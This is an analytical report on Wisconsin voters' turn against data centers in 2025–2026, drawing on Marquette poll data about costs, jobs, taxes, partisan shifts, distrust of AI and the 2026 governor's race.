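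Electricity bills are rising for several reasons. In April 2026, We Energies asked to raise residential rates by 15.2% over two years, which it estimated would add about $13 a month to a typical bill in 2027 and another $8 to $9 in 2028. The request was partly for generation to serve data centers, but it also covered tree trimming, buried cables and aging equipment. *We Energies customers face another rate hike* (Kiefer, 2026) reports that regulators approved a smaller increase in November and limited shareholders' returns.

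One commissioner said Wisconsin electric bills had risen 24.6% since 2020. Data centers' own electricity use can explain little of that, because the state's first hyperscale AI data center became fully operational only in June 2026. Voters who expect higher bills have a stronger case, but their case depends on transmission costs and on whether the new protections hold.

### New power plants and land

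Thirty-one percent of voters chose the need for new power plants as a cost of data centers, and utilities and their critics agree that data centers require them. Chavez counted nearly three gigawatts of generation that We Energies was seeking approval for, including 1.4 gigawatts of gas. The Sierra Club linked five gas plant proposals to data centers.

Whether people see the plants as a cost depends partly on whether they live near them or work on them. Environmental groups object to the pollution and to delays in closing coal plants. WisBusiness' *Residents raise concerns on data center rate proposal* reports that James Meyer of the electrical workers' union forecast "thousands of well-paying, union construction jobs" in his testimony.

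Loss of rural land was the least common concern, at 20%. The sites are small compared with the state's farmland. Vantage is developing 672 acres in Port Washington and manages more than 1,900 acres of annexed land there, according to Richerson. Meta is building in a business park of more than 350 acres. Together, the annexed land and the business park cover about 2,250 acres, less than 0.02% of Wisconsin's nearly 14 million acres of farmland. Microsoft is using land already cleared for Foxconn.

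State totals mean little, though, to someone whose neighbor sells a farm for a data center. The power lines and power plants could also affect people who live far from any data center. The Port Washington project needs a new transmission line, and one proposed route crosses a 400-acre forested wetland at the headwaters of Cedar Creek.

### Jobs

Technical and other jobs were the benefit voters named most often. The three large projects would create nearly 2,000 full-time jobs, PBS Wisconsin reported in September 2026. That is less than 0.1% of the state's about three million jobs, or one permanent job for every $18 million invested, because most of the money goes into buildings and equipment that need few people to run them.

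Building a data center employs more people than running one, but only temporarily. In Mount Pleasant, KABA reported 4,000 to 5,000 construction jobs at the peak and more than 500 permanent jobs in the first phase, with hundreds more to follow. Yet more voters chose technical and other jobs (44%) than construction jobs (25%). They may have valued permanent jobs more, or expected more of them than the companies plan.

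Neither figure includes suppliers. At Switchgear Power Systems, a 400-person company in Winneconne, just over a third of the workers make data center components, its chief executive told PBS Wisconsin. Some of those jobs don't depend on Wisconsin projects, since Switchgear also supplies data centers in other states. An industry group estimates the total impact in Wisconsin at $13 billion, including suppliers, construction and education.

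Independent economists at UW–Madison's Center for Research on the Wisconsin Economy (CROWE, 2026) also studied $9.6 billion of pending and paused projects, including $8 billion for a disputed site in Janesville. They calculated that permanently losing half of the investment would cost the state $1.2 billion in value added over ten years, or $0.2 billion if Janesville is excluded. Both estimates imply that each dollar invested adds about 25 cents to Wisconsin's economy over a decade. The gain is much smaller than the investment, probably because the state imports much of the expensive equipment.

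### Taxes

The 35% of voters who chose local tax revenue can cite Mount Pleasant as an example. Microsoft pays about $20 million a year in property tax there, more than anyone else in Racine County, according to the Badger Institute's *Sales tax exemption isn't a subsidy*. The campus's assessed value rose from $10 million in 2017 to $1.2 billion, KABA reported. That is far below the $20 billion Microsoft plans to invest, partly because construction continues and partly because Wisconsin exempts computers from property tax.

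Tax revenue from a data center doesn't always reach schools and local services right away. Wisconsin municipalities often put large developments in a tax incremental district, where taxes on any increase in property value first pay for roads, pipes and other project costs. Schools and the county get their usual share of those taxes only after the district closes. Mount Pleasant created such a district for Foxconn, and Microsoft's campus is on that land.

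The state gives up sales tax on data centers under a 2023 exemption that covers construction and operation, as well as the original equipment and its replacements. To qualify, developers must invest a minimum of $50 million to $150 million over five years, depending on the county's population, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

The nonpartisan Legislative Fiscal Bureau estimates that the state will forgo $1.5 billion in sales tax during construction and $369 million a year once the facilities are running. These estimates cover the three large projects and a much smaller one in Verona, according to Wisconsin Watch (2026). At the 5% state rate, they correspond to about $30 billion of exempt purchases during construction and more than $7 billion a year afterward. The annual figure is high partly because operators often replace their servers.

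The estimated $369 million in forgone revenue comes to about $185,000 a year for each of the nearly 2,000 permanent jobs. The exemption looks like a very poor deal if the companies would have built in Wisconsin without it, but if they would have gone elsewhere, the state wouldn't have collected the tax anyway. Wisconsin Watch found it unclear whether the projects would have come without the exemption.

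The Badger Institute argues that taxing equipment so often would make many data centers unprofitable, and that other industries already get similar or better treatment. The Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told CBS 58 that the Fiscal Bureau's figures leave out the projects' wider economic benefits. Those benefits belong in the calculation, but it should also account for how many of them Wisconsin would have had without the tax break.

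## Testing the explanations for the shift

The Marquette polls offer more evidence for distrust of AI than for any other explanation, but distrust explains the shift only if voters began to connect it with data centers over the winter. Local disputes and signals from party leaders may have helped them make the connection. Rising living costs fit the smaller rise after February 2026 but not the jump before it, because voters' views of prices and of their own finances improved between October and February. Nobody can test these explanations directly, because the October poll asked about data centers but not about AI or electricity bills.

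### Disputes voters could have heard about

Microsoft dropped its plan for a data center in Caledonia, a village in Racine County, about a week before the October interviews began. The news can't by itself explain the rise after October, because everyone asked the data center question that month had just read about the decision in its introduction. It may still have affected opinion later by showing residents of other towns that objections could work.

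Data centers were already a prominent subject by then. The Washington Examiner reported that The Center Square had suggested the October question, and also reported the Menomonie dispute and the tax proposal in the table below.

| When | Place | What happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early October 2025 | Caledonia | Microsoft withdrew after residents objected | Before the October interviews |
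| By October 29, 2025 | Menomonie | Mayor Randy Knaack rejected a proposed data center | Before or around the October interviews |
| By October 29, 2025 | Port Washington | Officials were considering $450 million in property tax breaks for Vantage | Before or around the October interviews |
| November 2025 | Beaver Dam | Meta announced its data center | **Between October and February** |
| December 2025 | Port Washington | Police arrested three people at a council meeting about the Vantage project | **Between October and February** |
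| January 2026 | Madison | The city council passed a one-year moratorium | **Between October and February** |
| January 2026 | DeForest | The developer QTS gave up a proposed campus | **Between October and February** |
| April–May 2026 | Statewide | Regulators set terms for We Energies' data center customers and approved Meta's power contract | Between March and July |
| By August 2026 | Port Washington | A campaign to recall the mayor failed | After the October interviews |
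| August 2026 | Wisconsin Rapids | Residents spoke against a proposal at the planning commission | Around the August interviews |

Secrecy made some of these disputes worse. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before they share their plans, so residents can learn that a huge project is coming long before they find out whose it is. The agreements had become a campaign issue by August, when Tiffany was promising to ban them, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Backlash Upends Swing State Governor’s Race*.

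There were many disputes over data centers between October and February, but their timing is weak evidence that they changed voters' minds. Disputes also occurred before and after those months, and almost any four-month period in the series would contain several.

### Whether opinion moved most near the disputes

If people turned against data centers because of a fight in their own area, opposition should have grown most where the fights were. The Marquette Law School Poll gave October figures for four media markets, which are groups of counties that share local television stations. Its February release uses five regions, but two of them, the city of Milwaukee and the rest of the Milwaukee area, together roughly match the October Milwaukee market. The combined estimate below assumes the city supplied about one-fifth of the area's respondents.

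| Area | October | February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee | 53% | about 65% | about +12 |
| Madison | 63% | 75% | +12 |
| Green Bay | 50% | 67% | +17 |
| North and west | 53% | 75% | +22 |

Most of the best-known projects are in the Milwaukee market, in Caledonia, Mount Pleasant, Port Washington and Beaver Dam. Opposition there was slightly below the state average in October and rose no faster than elsewhere. Opposition rose most in the north and west, where the table lists only one dispute before February, in Menomonie.

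These differences are too small to support the opposite conclusion, that living near a project makes people like it. The margin of error on the change is about 12 points for Milwaukee and, if the other three areas have similar numbers of respondents, about 16 points for each of them. Chance could easily produce the gap between the largest and smallest increases. The figures do show that opposition rose in every part of the state, including places far from any large project.

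An effect confined to a few towns also might not show up in results for regions this big. Port Washington has about 13,000 residents, so a statewide sample of 800 would include perhaps two of them.

A broader version of this explanation is that the disputes became statewide news, and people in Superior reacted to events in Port Washington. This version predicts no regional pattern, so the table can't be evidence against it. But it does predict that Wisconsin voters would have heard an unusual amount about data centers, and apparently they had not. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that in January 2026, 25% of U.S. adults had heard or read a lot about data centers, 50% a little and 25% nothing. In Wisconsin a few weeks later, only about one voter in five had heard a lot. Those who had were hardly more likely than others to say the costs outweigh the benefits.

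The broader version also does not easily explain the difference between the parties. Republicans watch the same local news and live in the same regions as Democrats, yet their opinion barely moved between October and February. Disputes could have drawn attention to data centers, but something else must have made Democrats and Republicans respond so differently.

### Whether voters followed their parties

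When the October results came out, Franklin said that "the partisan lines are not clearly drawn at this point" (Pittman, 2025, *Marquette poll takeaways*). Franklin contrasted data centers with the Affordable Care Act, which the parties had argued about for years. Franklin expected a divide if party leaders began to campaign on data centers, and suggested checking back in a year or two.

The partisan gap grew from 3 points in October to 30 in February. At a presentation of the results, Franklin recalled the earlier remark and said, "I now rest my case," according to Marquette Wire, the university's student news outlet.

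Franklin was right that a gap would appear, but that doesn't establish why it did. His October prediction depended on leaders campaigning on the issue, and few voters were following the state campaigns that winter. In February, only 8% had heard a lot about the race for governor, compared with 6% in October, and 35% had heard nothing. Almost two-thirds of Democratic primary voters had not chosen a candidate. Candidates whom most Democrats couldn't identify seem unlikely to have moved Democratic opinion by 29 points.

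National politicians are a more plausible source of the shift. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025. Trump, who had promoted AI construction throughout 2025, said in January 2026 that technology companies should pay for their own electricity. Democrats may have followed Sanders, or turned against data centers because they associated them with Trump. Marquette didn't ask voters whether they connected data centers with either politician.

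The same February survey gives an example of how quickly party positions can change. In October, 92% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats favored Wisconsin's law allowing licensed concealed carry. In January, Border Patrol agents in Minneapolis killed Alex Pretti, who had a permit and was carrying a gun. In February, 88% of Democrats but only 56% of Republicans said Pretti had a constitutional right to have the gun at a protest. The Marquette Law School Poll took this as a sign of "how malleable even long-held positions can be" when leaders contradict them.

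The two gun questions are different, and the shooting may have influenced people more than anything politicians said about it. But if partisans can change their views on guns in four months, they could also do so on data centers, about which most of them had no settled view.

#### What the March results do to this explanation

The gap fell to 15 points in March. Some of the fall may have been chance, but party signals explain the rest poorly, because nothing obvious happened in those four weeks to make Democratic leaders friendlier to data centers or Republican leaders more hostile.

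As of March, the evidence for a party divide depended on the February survey. The gap grew by 12 points between October and March, with a range of −4 to +28, so without the February survey nobody could have said with confidence that a divide had appeared. By August the gap was 30 points, which confirms the divide. That is 27 points wider than in October, with a range of 10 to 44. Franklin's prediction was therefore correct, though February's figure probably exaggerated how far the parties had separated by then.

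Party signals are much worse at explaining the Republican shift. If Republicans were following a president who favored building data centers, their opposition should have stayed flat or fallen, but it rose by 12 points between February and July. By the end of July, BridgeTower Media was describing politicians in both parties as "echoing the negative talking points" and presenting this as a consequence of public opinion. The order of events suggests that it was at least partly right. Politicians who read polls tend to repeat what voters already think, so it is easy to mistake their statements for the cause of public opinion.

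The candidates' positions in August don't match the partisan gap either. Tiffany, the Republican, wanted to end state subsidies for data centers, protect farmland and make developers absorb the costs. Crowley, the Democrat, had opposed a statewide moratorium during the primary and had not ruled out tax incentives, The Daily Signal reported. Yet 94% of Democrats said the costs outweigh the benefits, compared with 64% of Republicans. If voters had been taking their views from the candidates, the gap should have been smaller or even reversed.

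The public also did not clearly associate either party with the wider issue of AI. In a national survey reported in Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 25% trusted Republicans more, and a majority trusted neither or didn't know.

### Whether distrust of AI drove the change

Views on the pace of AI development are closely related to views of data centers. In February, 79% of voters who thought AI was moving too quickly said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits, compared with 45% of those who thought its pace was about right or too slow. In March, the Marquette Law School Poll also found 79% among people who thought AI was moving too quickly, and 49% among those content with the pace.

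Party can't fully account for this relationship. If views of AI were related to views of data centers only because Democrats worry more about AI, every group of voters would fall somewhere between the Republican and Democratic figures, depending on its mix of partisans. In February those figures were 55% and 85%, but the figure for voters comfortable with AI's pace was 45%. In March it was 49%, compared with 62% for Republicans. Even a group made up entirely of Republicans shouldn't have been that low unless views of AI mattered in their own right or reflected some other difference between the groups.

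The relationship in February between views of AI and views of data centers can explain the change since October only if more voters came to distrust AI or voters who already distrusted it turned against data centers.

The October Marquette Law School Poll questionnaire contains no question about AI, so there is no baseline. It's possible, though, to work out what the baseline would have had to be. If *x* is the share of voters who say AI is moving too quickly, and the costs share in each group stays at its February level, then

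statewide costs share = 79*x* + 45(1 − *x*)

With February's 73% saying "too quickly", this gives 70%, which matches the published result. To get October's 55%, *x* would have to be 29%, so the share of voters saying "too quickly" would have had to rise by 44 points in four months. A rise that large, three times the change in opinion it is supposed to explain, is very hard to believe.

The share was also fairly stable when Marquette measured it twice, falling from 73% in February to 69% in March, which is within the margin of error. By the formula, a four-point fall should lower the costs share by a little over one point. The costs share fell by one point, but neither change is large enough to mean much.

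The same arithmetic shows that growing distrust alone cannot explain the later rise. For it to produce August's 78%, 97% of voters would have to say that AI is moving too quickly. At least one of the two groups must therefore have become more negative about data centers.

The remaining possibility is that many voters distrusted AI in October but had not yet connected it with the data centers being built in Wisconsin. Suppose 73% already thought AI was moving too quickly, and the costs share among the others was 45%, as in February. The costs share among the worried group would then have been about 59% in October and would have had to rise 20 points to reach February's 79%. That is a large change, but believable for an issue that most people had only begun to notice.

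The calculation shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't prove it. Over the winter, voters may have learned what data centers are for, but the calculation would also fit if people who worry about new technology in general had reacted to stories about water. Marquette's question doesn't mention AI, and the published results don't show what respondents thought data centers were for.

Distrust of AI also doesn't explain why Democrats moved first. In Navigator's survey, nearly equal shares of Democrats (63%) and Republicans (59%) wanted more regulation of AI. The distrust doesn't seem to come from unfamiliarity, since Franklin told the Wisconsin Radio Network that even people who regularly use AI think it is bad for society.

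### Whether living costs drove the change

Data centers use a lot of electricity, so voters who feel poorer might blame them for rising bills. If this explains the shift, voters should have felt more financial pressure in February than in October. The trend tables in the poll's August release and the issue rankings in each wave's release make this easy to check.

| Measure | October | February | March | July | August |
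|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of data centers outweigh benefits | 55% | 70% | 69% | 76% | 78% |
| Better off than a year ago, minus worse off | −3 | +3 | −6 | −21 | −17 |
| Grocery prices have gone up | 76% | 68% | – | – | 81% |
| Gasoline prices have gone up | – | 18% | – | – | 81% |
| Trump's policies will increase inflation | 57% | 53% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Inflation is the most important issue | 27% | 34% | 35% | 42% | 43% |

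Most of these measures changed over the winter in ways that don't fit the explanation. Fewer voters said grocery prices had gone up, more said they were better off, and half said gasoline had become cheaper. Only the last row supports it, with the share naming inflation as their most important issue up seven points. Voters may have cared more about prices even as they saw fewer increases. But the share who were "very concerned" about inflation barely changed, from 69% in October to 70% in February.

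The pattern within the parties doesn't support the price explanation either. Between October and February, the share of Democrats who said grocery prices had gone up fell only from 97% to 93%, while Democrats' opinion of data centers changed by 29 points.

Electricity is the most relevant cost, but Marquette didn't ask about it until February. In that poll, 46% of voters were very concerned about the cost of electricity, and this group was more likely to say the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. The relationship is too weak to have produced the shift. If voters at each level of concern had answered in October as they did in February, about 80% of voters would have had to be "not at all concerned" about the cost of electricity for the statewide share saying the costs outweigh the benefits to be 55%, compared with 3% who were "not at all concerned" in February.

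Concern about electricity costs can't explain the partisan gap either. In February, 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans were very concerned about them. Even if those extra ten Democrats in every hundred would otherwise have been "not at all concerned", the difference would account for only about two points of the 30-point gap.

Living costs are a more plausible explanation after February. The war with Iran began on February 28, gasoline prices rose sharply, and by July twice as many voters said they were worse off as said they were better off. Opposition to data centers rose by seven points between March and July. But the two trends could easily be unrelated, and Trump's approval, satisfaction with local schools and several other measures also worsened over that period. By March, voters' view of their own finances had already worsened by nine points, but their opinion of data centers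 had not changed.

### Whether Wisconsin followed the country

If the cause was national, opinion should have shifted in other states at the same time, including those without disputes like Port Washington's. In Marquette's national polls, the share of respondents who said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits rose from 62% in late January 2026 to 69% in April, Columbia Gorge News reported.

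The best evidence for a national cause is the timing of the Republican shift. Among Republicans nationally, the costs share was 53% in January, 62% in April and 66% in July. Among Wisconsin Republicans, it was 55% in February, 62% in March and 67% in July. The figures are almost the same, even though the state and national samples are separate and the questions differ a little. If the cause were particular to Wisconsin, such as Tiffany's campaign or the We Energies rate case, this similarity would have to be a coincidence.

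Wisconsin was already at 70% in February, eight points above the national figure from three weeks earlier. If January's national sample was about as large as April's 982, this difference is a little larger than chance would usually produce. Wisconsin voters may have turned against data centers before the rest of the country, perhaps because so many projects were being discussed there. The gap could also exist because the national question had a different introduction, or because the national survey includes adults who aren't registered to vote.

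Marquette's national series has no October figure, so it can't show whether the country moved with Wisconsin between October and January. If national opinion also started near 55%, most of Wisconsin's winter shift was part of a national one. If it was already at 62% in October, Wisconsin began below the national average and then rose above it.

Even if Wisconsin's shift matched the national one exactly, the national shift would still need an explanation. A match would narrow the possible causes, though, because national news and AI itself reached every state, while Wisconsin's council meetings did not.

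### Research on what drives opposition

Most surveys about data centers in 2025 and 2026 describe what people dislike about them but don't test why people came to oppose them. In Pew Research Center's January survey, far more adults thought data centers were bad for the environment or for home energy costs than thought they were good. People may oppose data centers because they expect these harms, or they may dislike them for some other reason, such as distrust of the companies, and then answer every question about them negatively. A survey that interviews each person once can't tell which explanation is right.

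Tax breaks are a possible cause that Marquette has not examined. A 2025 Libertas Network poll found that most U.S. voters opposed having a data center built in their community, and that even more were opposed if the developer received tax incentives, according to the Washington Examiner. This suggests that subsidies add to opposition. The evidence would be stronger if the poll had mentioned the incentives to only a random half of respondents, because people who answer both versions in a row can guess the purpose of the second.

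Wisconsin voters had reason to think about subsidies by October 2025. The proposed tax breaks in Port Washington were public, and the state's sales tax exemption had already cost $70 million in its first two years.

Marquette's April wording test was a randomized experiment, but it tested only the effect of naming Google and Meta. Respondents who read the names were five points more likely than the others to say the costs outweigh the benefits, a difference that could be due to chance. Hostility to the two companies is therefore unlikely to explain much of the shift, at least when a survey question is the only reminder of them.

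The University of Virginia's studies of the psychological reasons for opposition began in June 2026, too late to test the winter shift.

### What a panel or an experiment would add

The account that fits most of the evidence has two stages. Over the winter, as projects and disputes multiplied, voters who already distrusted AI began to see data centers as part of AI. Democrats did so sooner, perhaps because they associated the AI boom with Trump. From the spring, a national change in opinion brought many Republicans to the same view, while higher prices made voters less willing to accept anything that might raise their bills. Each part of this account is consistent with the polls, but the links between the parts are inferred, and an explanation based on water or tax breaks could also fit most of the same figures.

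A panel study would be the best way to choose between these explanations. Interviewers would ask the same people about data centers, AI, electricity bills and local projects in October and again in February. If distrust of AI caused the shift, data center supporters who distrusted AI in October should have changed their minds more often than other supporters. If electricity bills caused it, most of the people who switched should be people who had grown more worried about bills.

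The panel would need to be fairly large. Of 800 people, about 360 would have started on the benefits side. If 240 of them thought AI was moving too quickly and 120 didn't, the two groups' rates of switching would have to differ by about 14 points before the difference was clearly larger than chance. Two or three thousand people would be better, about three times as many as Marquette interviews in one Wisconsin poll.

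An experiment would instead test what can change people's minds. To test party signals, a pollster could tell a random third of respondents that leading Democrats oppose data centers, tell another third that leading Republicans oppose them, and tell the rest nothing. With a sample of 850, this method could detect effects of about ten points. The pollster could also test the effect of reminding people of AI, describing a dispute in another town, or mentioning a rate increase. A large effect would show that a message can change the minds of people who have just read it, but not that voters had encountered it during the winter of 2025–26, which only interviews from that winter could show.

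A much cheaper step would be for Marquette to ask about the pace of AI in every wave that includes data centers. It asked that question in February and March, but its July release (Marquette Law School Poll, 2026) and its August release give no figures for it. Regular results would show whether opinions on AI and data centers move together, and whether people who are comfortable with AI have turned against data centers since March, when they were evenly divided.

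## Using the poll to predict elections and policy

Most Wisconsin voters had turned against data centers by the election of November 3, 2026, but there is little evidence that the issue decided the race for governor. Few voters ranked it as their main concern, and both nominees had supported data centers in the past. David Crowley won even though his opponent spent the fall attacking him as too friendly to data centers. Opposition has more effect in local disputes, where people can object to a project without abandoning their party.

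### When an opinion changes a vote

A voter who thinks data centers cost too much will choose a different candidate because of it only if the issue outweighs party loyalty and everything else in the campaign, the candidates differ on it, and the voter knows how they differ. If 78% of voters hold an opinion and both candidates say they share it, neither gains much.

An issue can also lower turnout if people stay home because neither candidate will do what they want. Marquette's figures are less useful for detecting this, since people who say they are certain to vote don't always vote.

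### How much voters cared

In August, the Marquette Law School Poll gave registered voters a list of ten issues and asked which one "matters MOST to you right now", then which came second. The last column below shows the total for both answers.

| Issue | Most important | Second most important | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation and the cost of living | 43% | 19% | 62% |
| Illegal immigration and border security | 12% | 11% | 23% |
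| Health insurance | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Jobs and the economy | 7% | 17% | 24% |
| Property taxes | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| Affordability of housing | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| Data centers | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| Abortion policy | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Public schools | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Crime in your community | 1% | 5% | 6% |

In the poll, 78% said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits, and 5% called data centers their most important issue. The two results are easy to reconcile, although Franklin described them to Martinez as a "real paradox". A voter who thinks the costs even slightly outweigh the benefits counts toward the 78%, but may still consider grocery prices or health insurance more important.

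The 5% has a margin of error of about two points and represents at most 45 people in the sample, too few to break down by party or region. It doesn't show whether those people supported or opposed data centers. Most were probably opponents, but a supporter, such as an electrician who expects years of work from the projects, could have given the same answer.

The ranking may understate how much some objections matter. A voter who dislikes data centers because of electric bills could have chosen inflation instead. News reports tend to call data centers the top "election issue" for 5% of voters, but the August question was about what mattered to people and didn't mention the election.

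Young voters were a possible exception in July, but the 14% of them who chose data centers amounted to only about 18 people.

An issue can rank low and still matter in a campaign. Abortion and public schools both ranked below data centers in August, but both were among the main disputes in the candidates' only debate, on October 21, according to *David Crowley, Tom Tiffany clash on taxes, abortion and private school vouchers* (Kertscher, 2026). The candidates had long-standing differences on abortion and vouchers, but mostly not on data centers.

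### The most votes the issue could move

Simple arithmetic puts a ceiling on the effect. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If *s* is the share of voters who put data centers first, and *n* is the net share of that group who switch toward one candidate, then

change in the lead = 2 × *s* × *n*

The table applies this to the 5% who named data centers as their most important issue and to the 12% who named them first or second. It assumes these shares were the same among people who voted as among all registered voters.

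| Net share of the group who switch | If the group is 5% of voters | If the group is 12% of voters |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 points | 24 points |
| Half | 5 points | 12 points |
| One in five | 2 points | 4.8 points |
| One in ten | 1 point | 2.4 points |
| One in twenty | 0.5 points | 1.2 points |

The top row shows the maximum, which would require every voter in the group to have favored the same candidate at first and then switched. The second row shows the result if the group had started out evenly divided and everyone in it had ended up with one candidate.

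The true effect was probably near the bottom of the table. Nearly all partisans in Marquette's final survey supported their own party's nominee, so few could have crossed over for any reason. People who put data centers first may have been less loyal than other partisans, but they would have had to be much less loyal to move the lead by several points. Someone who stays home changes the lead by only one vote, half as much as someone who switches.

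An effect of one point could still decide a close race, such as the Democratic primary of August 11, 2026. Crowley beat Francesca Hong, a state representative from Madison, by 3,673 votes (Ross, 2026, *Crowley beats Tiffany to become first Black governor in Wisconsin history*). That was less than half a percentage point, so Hong could have won if one primary voter in 400 had switched from Crowley to her. With a margin that small, data centers or almost any other issue could have decided the primary.

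### Where the candidates stood

Tiffany's position on data centers changed during the campaign. In January 2026, while a member of Congress, he backed a federal bill meant to speed up their construction and called them "exciting new technology", according to Baram (2026), in *Wisconsin GOP Candidate Is Exploiting the Data Center Backlash*. By May, he was promising to repeal the state tax breaks that attract them. Baram also reports that Tiffany linked data centers to the solar and wind projects he had opposed for years.

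By the August primary, Tiffany had a slogan, "We are America's Dairyland, not America's Dataland." According to FOX6 News Milwaukee's *Wisconsin governor race* (2026), he promised to repeal the subsidies, end the nondisclosure agreements that hide local deals, and ban land purchases by foreign adversaries. He also said that data centers should not raise household electric bills and that residents should have a say before construction begins, but the article does not list a statewide construction ban among his promises.

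Crowley had sounded more enthusiastic. At a forum during the primary campaign, he said Wisconsin had a chance to become "AI and a data hub" for the whole country and "for the entire globe", according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. He had also opposed a statewide moratorium and had not ruled out tax incentives.

Reporters disagreed about how much Crowley and Tiffany differed on data centers. In August, *Wisconsin governor race* (Calvi, 2026) presented them as differing on "guardrails" for the centers. In early September, the Wisconsin State Journal ran a report headlined *On data centers, Crowley and Tiffany more alike than different* (Schmidt, 2026). In October, *Have David Crowley and Tom Tiffany both expressed support for data centers?* (Kertscher, 2026) answered yes, citing Crowley's remark about a global hub and Tiffany's vote for faster permits.

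These accounts are compatible because the candidates had similar records but made different promises. Tiffany took the firmer line against data center subsidies, so a voter who judged the candidates by their platforms would have had some reason to prefer him. A voter who wanted construction to stop had no obvious candidate.

#### The Democratic primary

Crowley's narrow win over Hong in the Democratic primary is evidence against the idea that opinion on data centers decides elections. Crowley opposed a ban on data center construction, but the Marquette Law School Poll, which began the day after the primary, found that 83% of Democrats favored a ban for at least a year.

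Smith and Patel (2026) argue in *What Wisconsin’s Democratic primary reveals about data center politics* that voters' views may be more nuanced than for or against. The primary result is consistent with that, but Democrats could also have had strong views on data centers and voted on something else. Crowley had Governor Evers's endorsement and a surge of money from Democrats who feared that Hong, a democratic socialist, would lose in November. Ross also mentions missteps by Hong's campaign. Crowley and Hong differed in so many ways that we can't determine the effect of any one issue from the vote.

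Comparing Hong with the nominees on data centers requires Hong's own statements. In August, 84% of voters applied the label "democratic socialist" to Hong, but that label isn't a position on data centers.

In August, 98% of Democrats with a favorable view of Hong planned to vote for Crowley in the general election, and none planned to vote for Tiffany. Any unhappiness with Crowley's position on data centers didn't lead them to support Tiffany, who was promising to end the subsidies. It may have made them less enthusiastic, since 52% were very enthusiastic about voting, compared with 63% of Democrats favorable to Crowley. But Hong had just lost a close primary, which would explain the difference even if data centers played no part.

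### Whether voters knew the difference

As the general election began in August, 38% of voters hadn't heard enough about Crowley to have an opinion, compared with 18% for Tiffany. Tiffany's campaign took advantage of this by running television ads about "Data Center David Crowley", which included video of the remark about a global hub. Crowley's campaign responded by citing Tiffany's votes in Congress, including one for Trump's 2025 spending bill, which contained tax breaks for data center builders.

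In September, Franklin said the volume of advertising had "dramatically increased Crowley's unfavorable ratings with Republicans" and had also hurt Crowley with independents. *Crowley Holds Slim Edge Over Tiffany In New Marquette Poll* (Kremer, 2026) reports that Crowley's support among independents fell 11 points in a month, mostly to "undecided". Franklin was referring to all the advertising, and the data center ads were only part of it.

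The drop may not have been real, because each wave had only 60 or 70 independents who were likely voters, and a change of 20 points between two waves that small could be chance. Crowley's support in this group was 55% in August, 44% in September and 56% in October, so any damage the ads did among independents had disappeared from the poll by the end of the campaign.

While their nominee was attacking data centers, Republicans didn't become more hostile to them. The share of Republicans who said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits was 67% in July, 64% in August and 57% in September, according to Martinez. In September it was 83% among independents and 90% among Democrats. The ten-point fall among Republicans is barely larger than chance would usually produce, but a successful campaign against data centers should have raised the figure. Republican voters may have taken the ads as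 an attack on Crowley and not as a reason to reconsider data centers.

Conway writes that by late October voters saw Crowley as doing more on data centers, health care costs and education, and Tiffany as doing more on taxes. This is nearly the opposite of what Tiffany's ads were meant to achieve. It may reflect party loyalty, because Democrats care more about data centers and tend to credit their own candidate. But "doing more on data centers" is also ambiguous, since some respondents could have meant that Crowley would do more to control them and others that he would do more to build them.

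### The election for governor

Crowley won the governor's race. With 64.8% of the vote counted on election night, he led Tiffany 54.8% to 45.2%, according to Ross. Tiffany conceded that evening (Jannene, 2026, *David Crowley Trumps Tom Tiffany, Wins Gubernatorial Race*). The certified results are the proper source for the final margin.

Crowley's 9.6-point lead is too large for data centers alone to have produced. If 5% of voters put the issue first, a net 96% of them would have had to switch to Crowley because of it. Even among the 12% who put it first or second, a net 40% would have had to switch.

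Journalists attributed the result to national politics, not data centers. Ross credited a favorable national climate for Democrats and noted that Trump's approval in Wisconsin had fallen to 37%, a record low in Marquette's polling. Shafer's *David Crowley is the favorite to win the race for governor* (2026) made the same argument before the election. In the final poll, only 14% of independents approved of Trump, and 42% of voters said they were worse off than a year earlier, while 16% said they were better off. CBS News identified Tiffany as a Trump ally in its headline, *Democrat David Crowley wins Wisconsin governor's race, defeating Trump ally Tom Tiffany* (2026).

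Data centers may still have affected the race. Tiffany might have lost by more without the issue. Republicans and their allies spent $123.6 million of the record $195 million that WisPolitics tracked in the race, and some of it paid for the data center ads. If those ads moved the lead by a point, the change would be too small to detect in the Marquette polls, which had Crowley ahead by five points in August, three in September and seven in October. The margin of error on each of those leads is about nine points.

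The issue may also have lost votes for both parties. *Trump keeps embracing data centers even as they become toxic* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026) reports that Trump kept promoting data centers for their economic benefits and their importance in the global AI race, even though they had become a liability in midterm races. Some Wisconsin voters may have held Trump's support against the Republican Party, while others held the hub remark against Crowley. Tiffany's attacks make sense as an attempt to keep voters from blaming Republicans. If the two effects were similar in size, they would have nearly cancelled out in the result.

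Before the vote, Franklin said campaigns had "put some bet on this being an important issue" but doubted that it was pivotal. The result gives no reason to change that view.

Local election returns could provide better evidence. A researcher could compare the change in the Republican vote share since 2022 in Port Washington, Mount Pleasant and Beaver Dam with the change in similar towns that have no data center. A difference would suggest that the issue had moved votes, although new workers and residents drawn by a large construction project could also shift the results. If there were no difference, the result would be harder to interpret, because people could be furious about a project and still see no reason to punish one nominee over the other.

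### Support for a ban on construction

Marquette's August survey also asked whether voters supported "a ban on data center construction for at least a year". The table shows the results beside the shares of voters in the same survey who said the costs of data centers are greater than the benefits.

| Group | Costs outweigh benefits | Favor a ban | Oppose a ban | Difference between costs and ban |
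|---|---|---|---|---|
| All registered voters | 78% | 67% | 33% | 11 points |
| Republicans | 64% | 53% | 46% | 11 points |
| Independents | 80% | 67% | 33% | 13 points |
| Democrats | 94% | 83% | 17% | 11 points |

In all three groups, support for a ban was 11 to 13 points lower than the share of voters who said data centers' costs outweigh their benefits, and the partisan gap was 30 points on both questions. Each group evidently included some voters who held that view but didn't want to stop the projects.

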